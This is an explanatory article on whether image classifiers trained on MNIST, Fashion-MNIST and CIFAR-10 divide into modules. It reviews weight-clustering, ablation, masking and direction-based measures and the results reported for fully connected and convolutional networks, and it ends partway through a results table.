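# Testing modularity and interpretability in vision networks: what simple image tasks can show and what harder benchmarks need

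## What is a modular vision network, and why look for one on small image datasets?

A vision network is an artificial neural network that takes images as input. It is modular if it divides into parts, or modules, that work largely independently. Engineers seldom impose such a division. They choose a general layout, train the network on labelled pictures, and end up with thousands or millions of numbers whose arrangement nobody planned. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces modules anyway, and whether a person could then understand the network one module at a time. Researchers often run these experiments on small collections of tiny pictures, such as handwritten digits or thumbnail photographs of frogs and trucks.

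### How an image classifier works

Nearly all the networks in these experiments are image classifiers. A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel for greyscale and three for colour, and returns a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is its answer.

Between the input pixels and the output scores are layers, each made up of units. In the simplest case, a unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is called the unit's activation. Weights stay the same once training ends, while activations differ from image to image. Stanford's course notes, *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, describe the whole network as a single differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores.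 Differentiable means that one can calculate how a slight change in any weight would change the error. Training repeats that calculation over many labelled images, each time shifting the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. In its plain form, training is based only on this error, and no term in it favours dividing the work neatly among different parts of the network.

In a *fully connected network*, the image enters as one long list of numbers, and each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. This layout doesn't take into account which pixels are neighbours, so the network would learn just as well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. It also needs a lot of weights. Connecting a 28 by 28 pixel image to a layer of 512 units takes 401,408 weights.

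A *convolutional network* has a layout designed for images. It applies a small filter of weights, often three pixels by three, at every position, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. The responses to one filter form a map, or channel, and each layer has many channels. Because the network reuses weights across positions, it needs far fewer of them. One demonstration classifier on a Stanford course page sorts CIFAR-10 photographs with 17 layers and only 7,000 parameters. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral dissertation on modularity, treats each channel as one unit, which makes sense because every position in a channel shares the same weights. A unit is therefore a single neuron in a fully connected layer and a whole channel in a convolutional one.

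*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the *vision transformer*, which adapts a design from language models. It cuts the image into square patches, so a 224 by 224 pixel image yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a learned code for the patch's position. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every patch's vector with a weighted mixture of all the patches' vectors, and a small fully connected network then processes each vector separately. One extra vector, attached at the start, gathers information across the layers, and the final step computes the class scores from that vector alone. The mixing weights depend on the image, so the link between two patches has no fixed strength that one could read off the trained network, which makes it harder to classify connections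 as strong or weak.

A vision transformer also has to learn almost all spatial relations from data, so small datasets are poorly suited to training one from scratch. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained theirs on about 1.3 million images without strong safeguards against overfitting, its accuracy was a few percentage points below that of convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million images, it matched or exceeded them.

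### Structure, function and specialization

Suppose a restaurant cooks in two rooms connected by a small hatch. The cooks in each room work closely together and pass little through the hatch. This is *structural modularity*, which an inspector could establish without examining the food. *Functional modularity* describes how much different dishes depend on different rooms. The kitchen is highly functionally modular if closing the left room stops only the desserts and closing the right room stops only the main courses. *Specialization* describes a single room. A room that makes 90% of the desserts and a third of the main courses specializes in desserts, though closing it would affect both.

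Either property can occur without the other. Each room might cook half of every dish, in which case the inspector learns nothing about the menu from the wall. Or a pastry cook and a grill cook might share one open room and talk all day, yet do entirely different jobs.

Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's weights divide its units into groups with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. Functional modularity is the degree to which different functions depend on different parts of the network. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) describe functional modularity using criteria that go back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A module should perform only part of the overall function, respond only to certain kinds of input, and have limited access to information outside itself. Damage to it should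 leave the other modules working. Part of a network may meet some of these criteria and fail others, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether a given network is modular.

Filan's notion of modularity requires both structural separation and functional specialization. A network must have separate parts to have modules at all, but locating them helps us understand the network only if they are specialized. Béna and Goodman found that structural modularity does not in general guarantee specialization. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, caution that even a network with built-in modules can hold the same information several times or in entangled form.

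### Why modules would make a network easier to understand

Interpretability is the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Filan draws the case for modules from ordinary programming, where a reader can work through one part of a program without keeping the rest in mind. Without modules, understanding any component means considering a large fraction of the others. The largest networks have trillions of parameters, and a single neuron can connect to more than 10,000 others, so going through them one at a time is hopeless.

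Modularity could reduce the number of interactions a researcher has to study. Among 1,000 units, there are 499,500 pairs that might interact. If the units fall into ten modules of 100, only 49,500 of those pairs, about a tenth, lie inside a module, and a researcher could study them one module at a time. This works only if little of importance passes between modules; otherwise, the researcher also has to study the pairs that span them.

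Two networks can behave identically on their training images but differently on new ones. Filan hopes that an account of the computation inside them would let people predict the difference. Rossigneux and Haroun point out that other researchers want modules for efficiency, because a network that uses only some of its modules for each image does less computation. Modules that save computation are not necessarily ones a person can understand.

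Researchers use the same set of methods to look for modules and other understandable parts of a network. One method is *ablation*, which tests cause and effect by removing a part, or replacing its activity with zero or an average, to see what the network can no longer do. Recording which units are active for which images may reveal little about how the network works. Béna and Goodman repeat a comparison from neuroscience, that pictures of a car's speedometer show the car's speed but very little about what makes it move.

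A *circuit* is a small set of a network's components that is enough to reproduce one of its behaviours. Filan's example, from earlier work on image classifiers, is a car detector that adds up the outputs of detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. Circuits are not necessarily modules, because the wheel detector might also be part of a bicycle circuit.

The natural parts of a network may not be groups of units. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains that single units often respond to several unrelated things. This has led researchers to look for meaningful directions in the space of activations, which are particular combinations of activity across many units. One tool for finding them is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents a layer's activations with a few active features from a large learned set, then rebuilds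 the original activations from those features.

An *attribution map* is a picture marking the input pixels that, according to some method, drove a prediction. The method might calculate how sensitive the class score is to each pixel, or cover parts of the image and measure how the score changes.

### The datasets, and why the small ones are popular

Four collections of images come up again and again in this work.

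| Dataset | Content | Image size | Classes | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28, greyscale | 10 | 70,000 (60,000 for training, 10,000 for testing) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothes, shoes and bags | 28 × 28, greyscale | 10 | 70,000 (60,000 for training, 10,000 for testing) |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 60,000 |
| ImageNet (challenge set) | Photographs of animals, objects and scenes | Varies; networks often take a 224 × 224 colour crop | 1,000 | 1,281,167 for training, 50,000 for validation, 100,000 for testing |

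An MNIST image consists of 784 numbers, a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072, and a 224 by 224 colour crop from ImageNet of 150,528. "ImageNet" can mean either the full collection or the challenge set, a selection with 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full collection held about 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories as of 2014. The challenge set's classes can also be more specific than CIFAR-10's. CIFAR-10 has one class for dogs, while the challenge set has 120 breeds and a published hierarchy that places each breed under broader headings.

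*Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) introduced a replacement for MNIST, which had become too easy, with networks already passing 99.7% accuracy on the digits. The new dataset uses product photographs from the online retailer Zalando, shrunk to MNIST's format so that researchers could switch datasets by changing a single web address. The paper attributes MNIST's popularity to its small size, which lets people check an idea quickly, and to the software libraries that include it ready to use.

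Small image datasets make it practical to train many networks, which researchers need to support claims about how training organises a network, since any single result might be a fluke. In one set of experiments on small fully connected networks, Filan trained ten per setting and compared each to 320 copies with randomly shuffled weights. For ImageNet, Filan used networks that other researchers had already trained. Dosovitskiy and colleagues estimated that training just one large vision transformer on 14 million images would take about 30 days on an eight-core specialised processor.

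Small networks also allow complete inspection. A network with 512 hidden units has 512 possible single-unit ablations and 130,816 possible two-unit ablations, and a researcher can run them all on a single graphics card. Béna and Goodman, whose experiments use modules of as few as 25 neurons, value this control because they can record activity and perform ablations on the same network, which is rarely possible in a brain. They argue that a measure of modularity can be rejected if it gives incoherent results even under these conditions.

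Biologists study fruit flies for similar reasons, and Sharkey and colleagues apply the idea of a "model organism" to interpretability. They think a good one would be open, cheap, easy to retrain from different random starting points, and representative of a broad range of systems. Classifiers trained on MNIST easily meet the requirements for cost and access, but it is much less clear whether they are representative.

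### A dataset is not yet a benchmark

A dataset is a set of labeled images. A benchmark also needs a task, a claim to test, a score, and a right answer to compare the result with. For example, Russakovsky and colleagues describe the ImageNet challenge as a public dataset together with an annual competition, and they used the same photographs for more than one contest. In one, a program had to name the object. In another, it also had to draw a box around the object, which required extra annotation and a different scoring rule.

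MNIST is a good benchmark for whether a program can read digits, but not for whether a network has divided itself into modules, because its labels record which digit each image shows and don't list the modules that a network trained on those images should contain. Sharkey and colleagues want interpretability benchmarks to compare explanations with *ground truth*, a right answer about the network that researchers know because they built it in or measured it exhaustively.

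One doubt about experiments on small images is that the task may not divide into parts. It is hard to name the smaller problems a program must solve to recognise a handwritten 7. Xiao and colleagues classified about 91% of the MNIST digits correctly with logistic regression, which has no hidden layer and so cannot contain internal modules. If a network trained on MNIST shows no modules, the reason could be how networks learn, a poor measure of modularity, or a task that doesn't require a division of labour. If the network does show modules, no one can check them against the parts of the problem.

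The other doubt is whether a method that passes every test on digits would still give correct answers on harder benchmarks. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a focus on small toy models can encourage methods that fail in more realistic settings. An ImageNet crop contains 192 times as many pixel values as an MNIST digit and belongs to one of 1,000 classes instead of ten. The network that processes it may be a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, where testing every pair of ablations is infeasible and attention changes the links between patches with each new image.

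## How is modularity measured, and do the measures agree?

Researchers have looked for modules in a network's weights, in the damage caused by ablation, in the activity of its units, and in directions in activation space that span several units. These methods define a module differently, so they can disagree about whether the same network is modular. If one method finds no modules in a network trained on MNIST, it may have missed modules that another would detect.

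### Clustering the weights

A measure based on weights needs only the trained network, not images. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) first turn the network into a graph, where each point is a unit and lines join units in neighbouring layers. Each line's weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between the two units, so −3 counts as much as 3. In a convolutional network, they add up the absolute values in the filter that connects a channel in one layer to a channel in the next.

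They then divide the units into groups and score the division with the *normalized cut*, or n-cut. A unit's degree is the total weight of its lines. For each group, n-cut takes the weight of the lines that leave the group and divides it by the sum of the degrees inside it. The score is the total over all k groups:

n-cut = (weight leaving group 1 ÷ total degree of group 1) + … + (weight leaving group k ÷ total degree of group k)

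A low n-cut means well-separated groups. For example, a network might have two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units, h1 and h2. The weights from x1 to h1 and from x2 to h2 are 4, and the other two are 1, so every unit has degree 5. The group {x1, h1} has a total degree of 10, and the connections leaving it have a total weight of 2, which gives 2/10 = 0.2. The group {x2, h2} also gives 0.2, and the sum is an n-cut of 0.4. If x1 instead has both weights of 4 and x2 has both weights of 1, no division into two groups works well, and the best one has an n-cut of about 1.10.

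If we pick a group at random and then pick one of the line-ends attached to its units, with heavier lines more likely to be picked, the probability that the line leads out of the group is n-cut divided by the number of groups. This probability is 20% in the first arrangement and about 55% in the second.

There are only seven ways to divide four units into two groups, but a network with a thousand units has far too many divisions to try them all. Filan and colleagues therefore use an approximation called spectral clustering. It first finds a few ways to assign a number to each unit so that the numbers of units joined by heavy lines are as similar as possible. (These assignments are eigenvectors of the matrix I − D⁻¹A, where A lists the line weights and D the degrees.) In the first arrangement, one such assignment gives 1 to x1 and h1 and −1 to x2 and h2. The method then treats each unit's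 numbers as coordinates and groups the units that lie close together. The researchers usually set the number of groups to 12.

A network can have a low n-cut even if training hasn't organised it. If a few weights are large and the rest are close to zero, some grouping will have a low n-cut wherever the large ones fall. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights at random within each layer, cluster the shuffled copy, and repeat this 50 times. If the original network has a lower n-cut than all 50 copies, it is better separated than its weight distribution alone would explain. The four-unit example would fail this test. Its weights have six distinct arrangements, two of which have an n-cut of 0.4, so about a third of the shuffles would tie with the original.

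A network can also beat its shuffles without being well separated. In one set of MNIST networks with 90% of their weights pruned, every network beat all its shuffles, but the average n-cut was 8.88, against 9.18 for the shuffled copies. With 12 groups, about 74% of a typical group's connection weight led out of the group, compared with 77% after shuffling.

Whether a network counts as modular can depend on how many groups it is divided into. Filan and colleagues trained 40 pruned networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and compared each with 320 shuffled copies. With two groups, none of the networks scored as more modular than all of its copies. With four groups 37 did, with seven groups all 40 did, and with ten groups 39 did. One likely reason for the two-group result is that the easiest way to split a network in two is to separate its early layers from its late ones. Shuffling within layers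 doesn't change the total weight between layers, so this kind of split scores the same in every copy.

The comparison also depends on how the weights are shuffled. In a pruned network, an ordinary shuffle changes both which connections exist and how strong they are, so the researchers also tried a shuffle that moved weights only among the surviving connections. The trained networks they examined had lower n-cuts than these copies, which in turn had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled ones. The gap between trained and fully shuffled networks therefore came partly from which connections survived pruning and partly from their strengths.

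A few networks had misleadingly low n-cuts, near zero, because a handful of units were almost completely disconnected from the rest. The researchers judged that these scores were not very informative about most of the network, so they trained replacement networks.

A more basic limitation is that n-cut measures how a network's units are connected but not how much signal passes between them. A weight counts in full even if the unit it feeds never becomes active. The graph also omits biases, the constants that a network adds to each unit's input, which can keep a unit inactive.

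### A second formula for the same weights

*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler score for a single layer of weights. The score is the sum of the squared weights inside groups, divided by the sum of all the squared weights. In the first arrangement above, it is (16 + 16) ÷ (16 + 16 + 1 + 1), or 32/34. The score is differentiable, so a network can also be trained to raise it.

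The two formulas agree on the first two rows below and disagree on the third.

| Weights | Groups | n-cut | Inside share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | {x1, h1} and {x2, h2} | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Rearranged | {x1, h1} and {x2, h2} | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Rearranged | {x1, h1, h2} and {x2} | 1.11 | 0.94 |

In the last row, almost all the weight lies in one large group, so the inside share is as high as in the modular arrangement. The n-cut stays high because every line from x2 leaves its group. The inside share is therefore informative only if the groups are similar in size. An arbitrary grouping into k such groups scores about 1/k.

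Golechha and colleagues found an inside share of about 0.6, against 0.5 by chance, for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and divided into two groups. They concluded that the groups were highly enmeshed. Even this small gap may overstate how separated the groups are, because a clustering algorithm searches for a good grouping, while the chance baseline of 1/k is the score of an arbitrary one. Filan and colleagues avoid this problem by running the same search on every shuffled copy. Still, a network can be more separated than chance, as many of theirs were, and heavily enmeshed.

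### Removing groups of units

Béna and Goodman found that separate wiring doesn't guarantee separate functions. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether the groups of units found by clustering do anything distinctive. They clustered units using either the weights or the correlations between the units' activity, and split each cluster by layer. Then they ablated one of the resulting groups at a time by setting all the weights into and out of it to zero.

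They call the resulting drop in accuracy the group's *importance*. *Coherence* is the degree to which the units in a group respond to related things or serve related purposes. To measure it, they calculated the drop in accuracy for each class and subtracted the smallest drop from the largest. A group used only to recognise trucks would have a large gap. They also used optimisation to construct an image that excited the whole group as strongly as possible. If one image can excite all the units at once, they probably respond to related features.

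Removing any 40 units from a layer is likely to do some damage, so these scores need a baseline. Hod and colleagues compared every group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, and summarised the comparisons with a Fisher statistic and an effect measure. The Fisher statistic is based on each group's rank among its random groups, with extra weight given to very high ranks, and its expected value by chance is 0.98. The effect measure compares each group's score with the average score of its random groups, and a value of 1 means no difference.

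The two summaries can disagree. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and clustered by weights across all layers at once, the Fisher statistic for importance was 1.50, well above chance, but the effect measure was 0.68, which means that removing a typical group did less damage than removing random units.

This can happen, for example, in a network with ten groups, where three do more damage than all 19 of their random counterparts and the other seven do less damage than all 19. The Fisher statistic is then about 1.12, above the chance level, although most of the groups matter less than random ones. Hod and colleagues count such a result as a success because they aim to pick out some groups worth studying. The effect measure is more relevant to whether the network as a whole divides into working parts.

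### Searching for the weights behind a function

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue that units may be the wrong things to group. They compare a unit to a wire because the weights do the computing, and two computations can pass through the same unit while using entirely different weights. So they start with a function and look for the weights that carry it out.

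The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Each weight gets an on-off switch whose probability of being on starts at 90%. Training adjusts these probabilities using examples of a single subtask, with a penalty that pushes switches towards off. The researchers then keep every weight whose switch is more than 50% likely to be on. The set of switches is called a *mask*, and the weights it keeps are the proposed module. The switches can only turn weights on or off because rescaling the weights could create a new function instead of uncovering an existing one.

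An inverted mask removes exactly the weights that a subtask needs. Csordás and colleagues tried this on a fully connected network that had learned two separate additions, a + b and c + d. Removing the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum to 20% and left the second at 94%. Removing the weights for the second sum cut its accuracy to 21% and left the first at 92%. This pattern, in which removing either part harms only that part's function, is a *double dissociation*.

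The researchers also measured how much two masks overlap, and this result also depends on the formula. Suppose one subtask uses 100 weights, another uses 400, and 80 weights belong to both. The shared weights are 19% of the 420 weights used in total, which makes the subtasks look fairly separate, but they are 80% of the smaller subtask's weights, which makes it look like part of the larger one. Csordás and colleagues report both ratios but rely mainly on the loss of accuracy, partly because it is often unclear how much sharing to expect.

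Masks also have a weakness, because finding one involves training. As Golechha and colleagues mention, other researchers have found subnetworks that perform well inside networks with untrained, random weights. A mask that solves a subtask therefore shows that the weights it keeps are sufficient for that subtask, but the full network might solve it differently. The inverted mask gives stronger evidence because it tests whether the full network performs worse without those weights.

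### Grouping units by their causes or their effects

Hod and colleagues found no clear difference in score between groups based on weights and groups based on activity. But two methods can score equally well and still produce different groups. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) tested directly whether different measures group the same units together.

One definition of a module is a cluster of units that function similarly, which can mean that they respond to similar inputs or that they have similar effects. For example, two units might both respond to a closed loop at the top of a digit, but one raises the score for 9 while the other lowers the score for 1. An *upstream* measure, which compares what drives the units, would group them together, but a *downstream* measure, which compares what they affect, might separate them.

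Lange and colleagues used two upstream measures. One is how strongly two units' activity rises and falls together across images, and the other is how similarly the units react to small changes in each pixel. They also used two downstream measures. One compares how changes in the two units alter the ten class scores. The other is a second derivative that measures how much one unit's effect on the error depends on the other's activity. They calculated all four with and without normalisation, giving eight measures.

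For each measure, they searched for the grouping with the highest Q, a score from network science. Q is the share of all similarity that lies inside groups, minus the share expected from each unit's total similarity. It can also be computed on graphs of weights. In the original four-unit example, 80% of the line weight lies inside the groups and the expected share is 50%, so Q is 0.3. In the rearranged example, no grouping scores above zero. An advantage of Q over n-cut is that the search also determines the number of groups.

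The researchers trained 270 fully connected networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. They trained nine networks for each of 30 settings of regularization (techniques for limiting overfitting). They discarded the 21 that failed to reach 80% accuracy, which left 249, and also analysed 500 untrained networks for comparison.

The upstream measures usually agreed with one another about which units belonged together, as did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. This contradicted the prediction, made before the study began, that all the measures would broadly agree. Agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training and was weak in lightly regularized networks. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so this agreement is poor evidence that a network has learned modules. Training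 slightly increased agreement between the two families.

*Dropout*, a technique that switches off random units during training, raised Q more than any other technique they tried, although they had also expected it to lower Q by spreading functions across many units. They attribute the increase to dropout producing groups of near-identical units, so that when one is off, another can supply the same information. Q is then high because the network contains spare copies, which is not what most people mean by a division of labour.

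These results come from small networks and one dataset, MNIST, which Lange and colleagues acknowledge may not have a meaningful modular solution. On a task that does divide into parts, grouping units by what they respond to might agree better with grouping them by what they affect. Until someone shows that it does, finding units that respond to the same things is weak evidence that they perform a single function together.

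### The search for a single definition

Lange and colleagues call the precise definition of a module an open problem. One candidate defines modules by information flow, as parts that pass few bits to each other. A signal that is on for half of all images carries up to one bit per image, and one that is on for nine images in ten carries up to about 0.47 bits.

Measuring what one part of a network sends to another is difficult, because two parts that receive the same image will have information in common even if nothing passes between them. One could instead replace one part's activity with its activity on other images and measure how much the second part's activity changes, but it isn't obvious which replacement values are right. This would also take a lot of computation, since one would have to compare many divisions of the network, and even 20 units can be divided into two groups in 524,287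 ways.

### Looking along directions

All the measures so far treat individual units or weights as the building blocks. Suppose a network represents two quantities, a and b, with two units. The first unit's activity is a + b and the second's is a − b. Removing either unit damages both quantities, so no test on individual units will separate them. But adding the two activities gives 2a, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2b, so the quantities lie along separate directions, at 45 degrees to the units' axes.

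*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) introduces a test that covers such cases. It multiplies a layer's activations by a matrix and divides the result into three blocks: one for function A, one for function B, and one for everything else. The type of matrix allowed determines what the test can find. A *permutation* only reorders the units, so it succeeds only if different units serve different functions. A *rotation* can also find new directions, provided they are at right angles to each other. An *invertible map* can also stretch and skew the space, so it can separate directions that are not at right angles, as it would need to if the two units carried a and a + b.

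Their strongest evidence comes from recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step. These networks have 256 units and perform simple decision tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals, not image classification. The researchers remove a block by setting its numbers to zero at every time step, transforming back to ordinary activations, and letting the network continue. The dissociation score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, with negative results set to zero.

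In one task, the networks judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, and intact networks were right about 87% of the time on both. Removing the motion block lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points on motion and 4 on colour. Removing the colour block lowered it by 31 points on colour and 3 on motion. The score is therefore 0.31 − 0.04, or about 0.27.

In another experiment, Saha and colleagues trained networks on 11 tasks at once and tried to separate two that have no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. In networks with tanh activations, the score was 0.00 when the researchers assigned units to tasks by how much their activity varied in each, 0.08 with the best permutation they could find, 0.37 with a rotation and 0.47 with an invertible map. Networks with softplus activations already scored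 0.59 at the level of units.

Some increase from one level to the next is expected, because each search includes the options of the one before. Every permutation is also a rotation (apart from a possible reflection), and every rotation is an invertible map. The researchers also started the search for an invertible map from the rotation they had already found. The informative result is the size of the increase in the tanh networks, where the score for units was zero.

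### Content and style in vision models

In vision models, Saha and colleagues looked for separate directions for content (the objects and layout of a scene) and style (its texture, colours and artistic rendering). They rendered each of 800 photographs in the style of each of 800 paintings, making 640,000 training images. They then trained a map to place images of the same scene close together in one block and images in the same style close together in another. For the test, they rendered 100 new scenes in 100 new styles.

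In a retrieval test, the researchers found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each block and counted how many shared its style or its content. In Swin-Base, a kind of vision transformer, neighbours in the style block matched the image's style only 1.1 times as often as neighbours in the content block did when the researchers used a permutation. The ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with an invertible map. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most other model families gave similar results. The main exception was the ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, where even an invertible map gave ratios below 1.3.

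Saha and colleagues describe dissociation under ablation in vision models in their abstract, but this experiment removed nothing from the models. It shows that content and style can be read from different directions, but not that the models use those directions separately. The researchers' motion and colour task shows how large that difference can be. A single direction predicted 77% of the variation in motion strength, and another did about as well for colour, yet removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In their discussion, they suggest a natural next step would be removing the content block to see whether a vision model loses the ability to recognise objects but can still judge texture.

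### Could a learned map find separation anywhere?

An invertible map is flexible enough that it might create a separation the network doesn't have, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps scored 0.26 on average, while random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.001 and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. In the networks with 11 tasks, the method also failed to separate pairs of tasks that overlap, scoring at most 0.05 under any setting. In Swin-Base, maps trained on randomly assigned content and style labels gave ratios close to 1.

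They also tested the method on stylised MNIST digits. It could not separate an image's exact content from which digit it shows, which is the correct result because the exact content determines the digit. It did separate content from style in the same images.

These controls are convincing for the recurrent networks, because the score there measures damage to the network's own performance. The vision result still has another possible explanation. A map trained on random labels will fail on new images whichever network it is applied to, because random labels contain no pattern that could carry over. But content and style already differ in the pixels. A painting style changes colours and fine texture across the whole picture, and an untrained network may preserve enough of this information for a flexible map to separate content from style.

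Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network, and perhaps to the raw pixels, would settle this. If either scored as high as the trained network, the separation would come from the images and the map, not from training. Saha and colleagues do not include an untrained network among their controls, although Lange and colleagues showed how useful one can be.

### What "not modular" can mean

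Saha and colleagues' tanh networks are modular if modules can be sets of directions, but not if they have to be sets of units. Both descriptions are correct but incomplete. The same is true for Filan and colleagues' pruned networks, which failed the shuffle test with two groups but nearly always passed it with ten.

A claim that a network is not modular is incomplete unless it specifies what the modules would be made of, how the researchers scored them and what they compared the score with. Most of the evidence on image classifiers concerns groups of units or channels, so a network that appears non-modular in these tests may still separate its functions along other directions in activation space.

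## What has been found in networks trained to classify images?

Several studies have looked for modules in image classifiers that were not designed to be modular. They found some structural modularity, but the amount often depended on the network's layout and how it was trained, even when the images stayed the same.

### Fully connected networks on three small datasets

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports early experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. The researchers trained each network and then pruned it, setting small weights to zero until 90% of all weights had been removed. They chose pruning because pressure to use fewer connections may be one reason that biological networks are modular.

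They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a reduced version of CIFAR-10, in greyscale and shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels so that all three datasets had the same format. For each dataset, they trained ten networks with dropout and ten without. They divided each network into four groups and compared its n-cut with those of 320 shuffled copies. In what follows, a network passes the shuffle test if its n-cut is lower than that of every copy.

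| Dataset | Test accuracy without dropout | Passed | Test accuracy with dropout | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 7 of 10 | 97.9% | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.3% | 10 of 10 | 86.9% | 10 of 10 |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 41.5% | 1 of 10 | 42.2% | 9 of 10 |

The CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were less modular than the table suggests. Before pruning, all ten had a higher n-cut than every one of their 320 shuffled copies, which means they were less modular than chance. After pruning, five still did. With dropout, all ten networks passed the modularity test before pruning and nine passed afterwards.

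Overfitting may explain the CIFAR-10 failures better than poor accuracy does. Without dropout, the networks reached 65% accuracy on their training images, against 43% with dropout. The networks without dropout misclassified more than half of the test images, but those with dropout were hardly more accurate, and nearly all of them passed.

The networks without dropout had nearly the same layout and training for all three datasets, so the differences between their results came from the dataset. But the results don't follow the difficulty of the images, since more networks passed on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST, which is easier. The ranking also depends on the number of groups. With two groups, all the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks failed, but nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks passed, with or without dropout.

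Even in the networks that passed, the groups were far from separate. The largest gap between real networks and their shuffled copies was in the Fashion-MNIST networks with dropout, where 43% of a typical group's connection weight led out of the group, compared with 50% in the copies.

A year later, Filan and colleagues used 12 groups and 50 shuffled copies to measure the effects of pruning and dropout separately. On MNIST without dropout, pruning lowered the average n-cut from 10.02 to 8.88, but it also lowered the average for the shuffled copies from 10.17 to 9.18. So about 86% of the improvement would have occurred with the weights in random order. The rest reflected how training had arranged the weights, and the gap between the networks and their copies roughly doubled, from 0.14 to 0.30. With dropout, pruning widened the gap from 0.33 to 0.90.

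Other ways of limiting overfitting had different effects. L1 regularization penalizes the total absolute size of the weights, and L2 regularization penalizes the sum of their squares. None of the ten fully connected networks trained with L1 passed, before or after pruning. On MNIST after pruning, their average n-cut was 10.06, compared with 2.72 for their shuffled copies. This is probably because L1 leaves a few strong weights, which must link up in a trained network to carry information from the pixels to the class scores. Shuffling breaks these paths into fragments that are easy to separate. With L2, one of the ten networks passed before pruning and six afterwards.

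### Networks that memorized noise

Filan and colleagues also trained the same kind of fully connected network on images made of random pixels, each with a random label from 0 to 9. These images have no strokes, shapes or classes to learn, so a network can only memorize them.

With 60,000 random images, the networks failed to learn the labels and stayed at about 10% accuracy. After pruning, none of them passed the shuffle test. Training for 1,000 passes through the images instead of 20 made no difference. This rules out the idea that the training procedure creates the structure even when the network learns nothing.

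The researchers then reduced the task to 3,000 random images. All ten networks without dropout memorized every label and passed the test. Their average n-cut was 8.75, compared with 9.15 for their copies, a slightly larger gap than on MNIST.

If a network can pass the test by memorizing noise, passing it on MNIST is not evidence that the network has divided digit recognition into meaningful parts. The comparison is imperfect because the memorizing networks trained on fewer images for more epochs. Repeating the MNIST experiment with 3,000 digits and the same number of epochs would make it fairer. But the MNIST networks would have to score much better than the memorizing ones before we could attribute their structure to the digits.

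### Convolutional networks and the training recipe

Changing the layout reversed the MNIST result. Filan and colleagues trained 40 small convolutional networks across MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, each with three convolutional layers of 64 channels and either dropout, L1, L2 or no regularization. The networks reached about 99% accuracy on MNIST and 90–92% on Fashion-MNIST, but none passed the test after pruning. The pruned MNIST networks trained without regularization had an average n-cut of 10.46, compared with 10.03 for their copies.

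Convolutional networks trained with L2 regularization showed the clearest modular structure before pruning but lost it afterward, which was surprising because pruning had helped in fully connected networks. Before pruning, all ten passed, and their average n-cut on MNIST was 8.05, against 10.25 for the copies. After pruning, none passed, and the average was 10.75, against 9.76 for the copies.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers switched to a version of VGG-16, a much deeper convolutional network, and used the ordinary colour images. These networks were 86% to 91% accurate, about twice as accurate as the earlier greyscale networks. The researchers trained five networks with each recipe and tested them before and after pruning. The table shows the average n-cut of the shuffled copies in brackets.

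| Training recipe | Before pruning | Passed | After pruning | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 8.19 (3.82) | 0 of 5 | 8.13 (3.60) | 0 of 5 |
| L1 | 5.29 (2.07) | 0 of 5 | 4.70 (0.74) | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | 8.55 (2.10) | 0 of 5 | 8.70 (1.73) | 0 of 5 |
| Dropout | 8.84 (8.28) | 0 of 5 | 6.34 (7.98) | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout and L2 | 8.36 (8.25) | 1 of 5 | 6.14 (7.99) | 4 of 5 |

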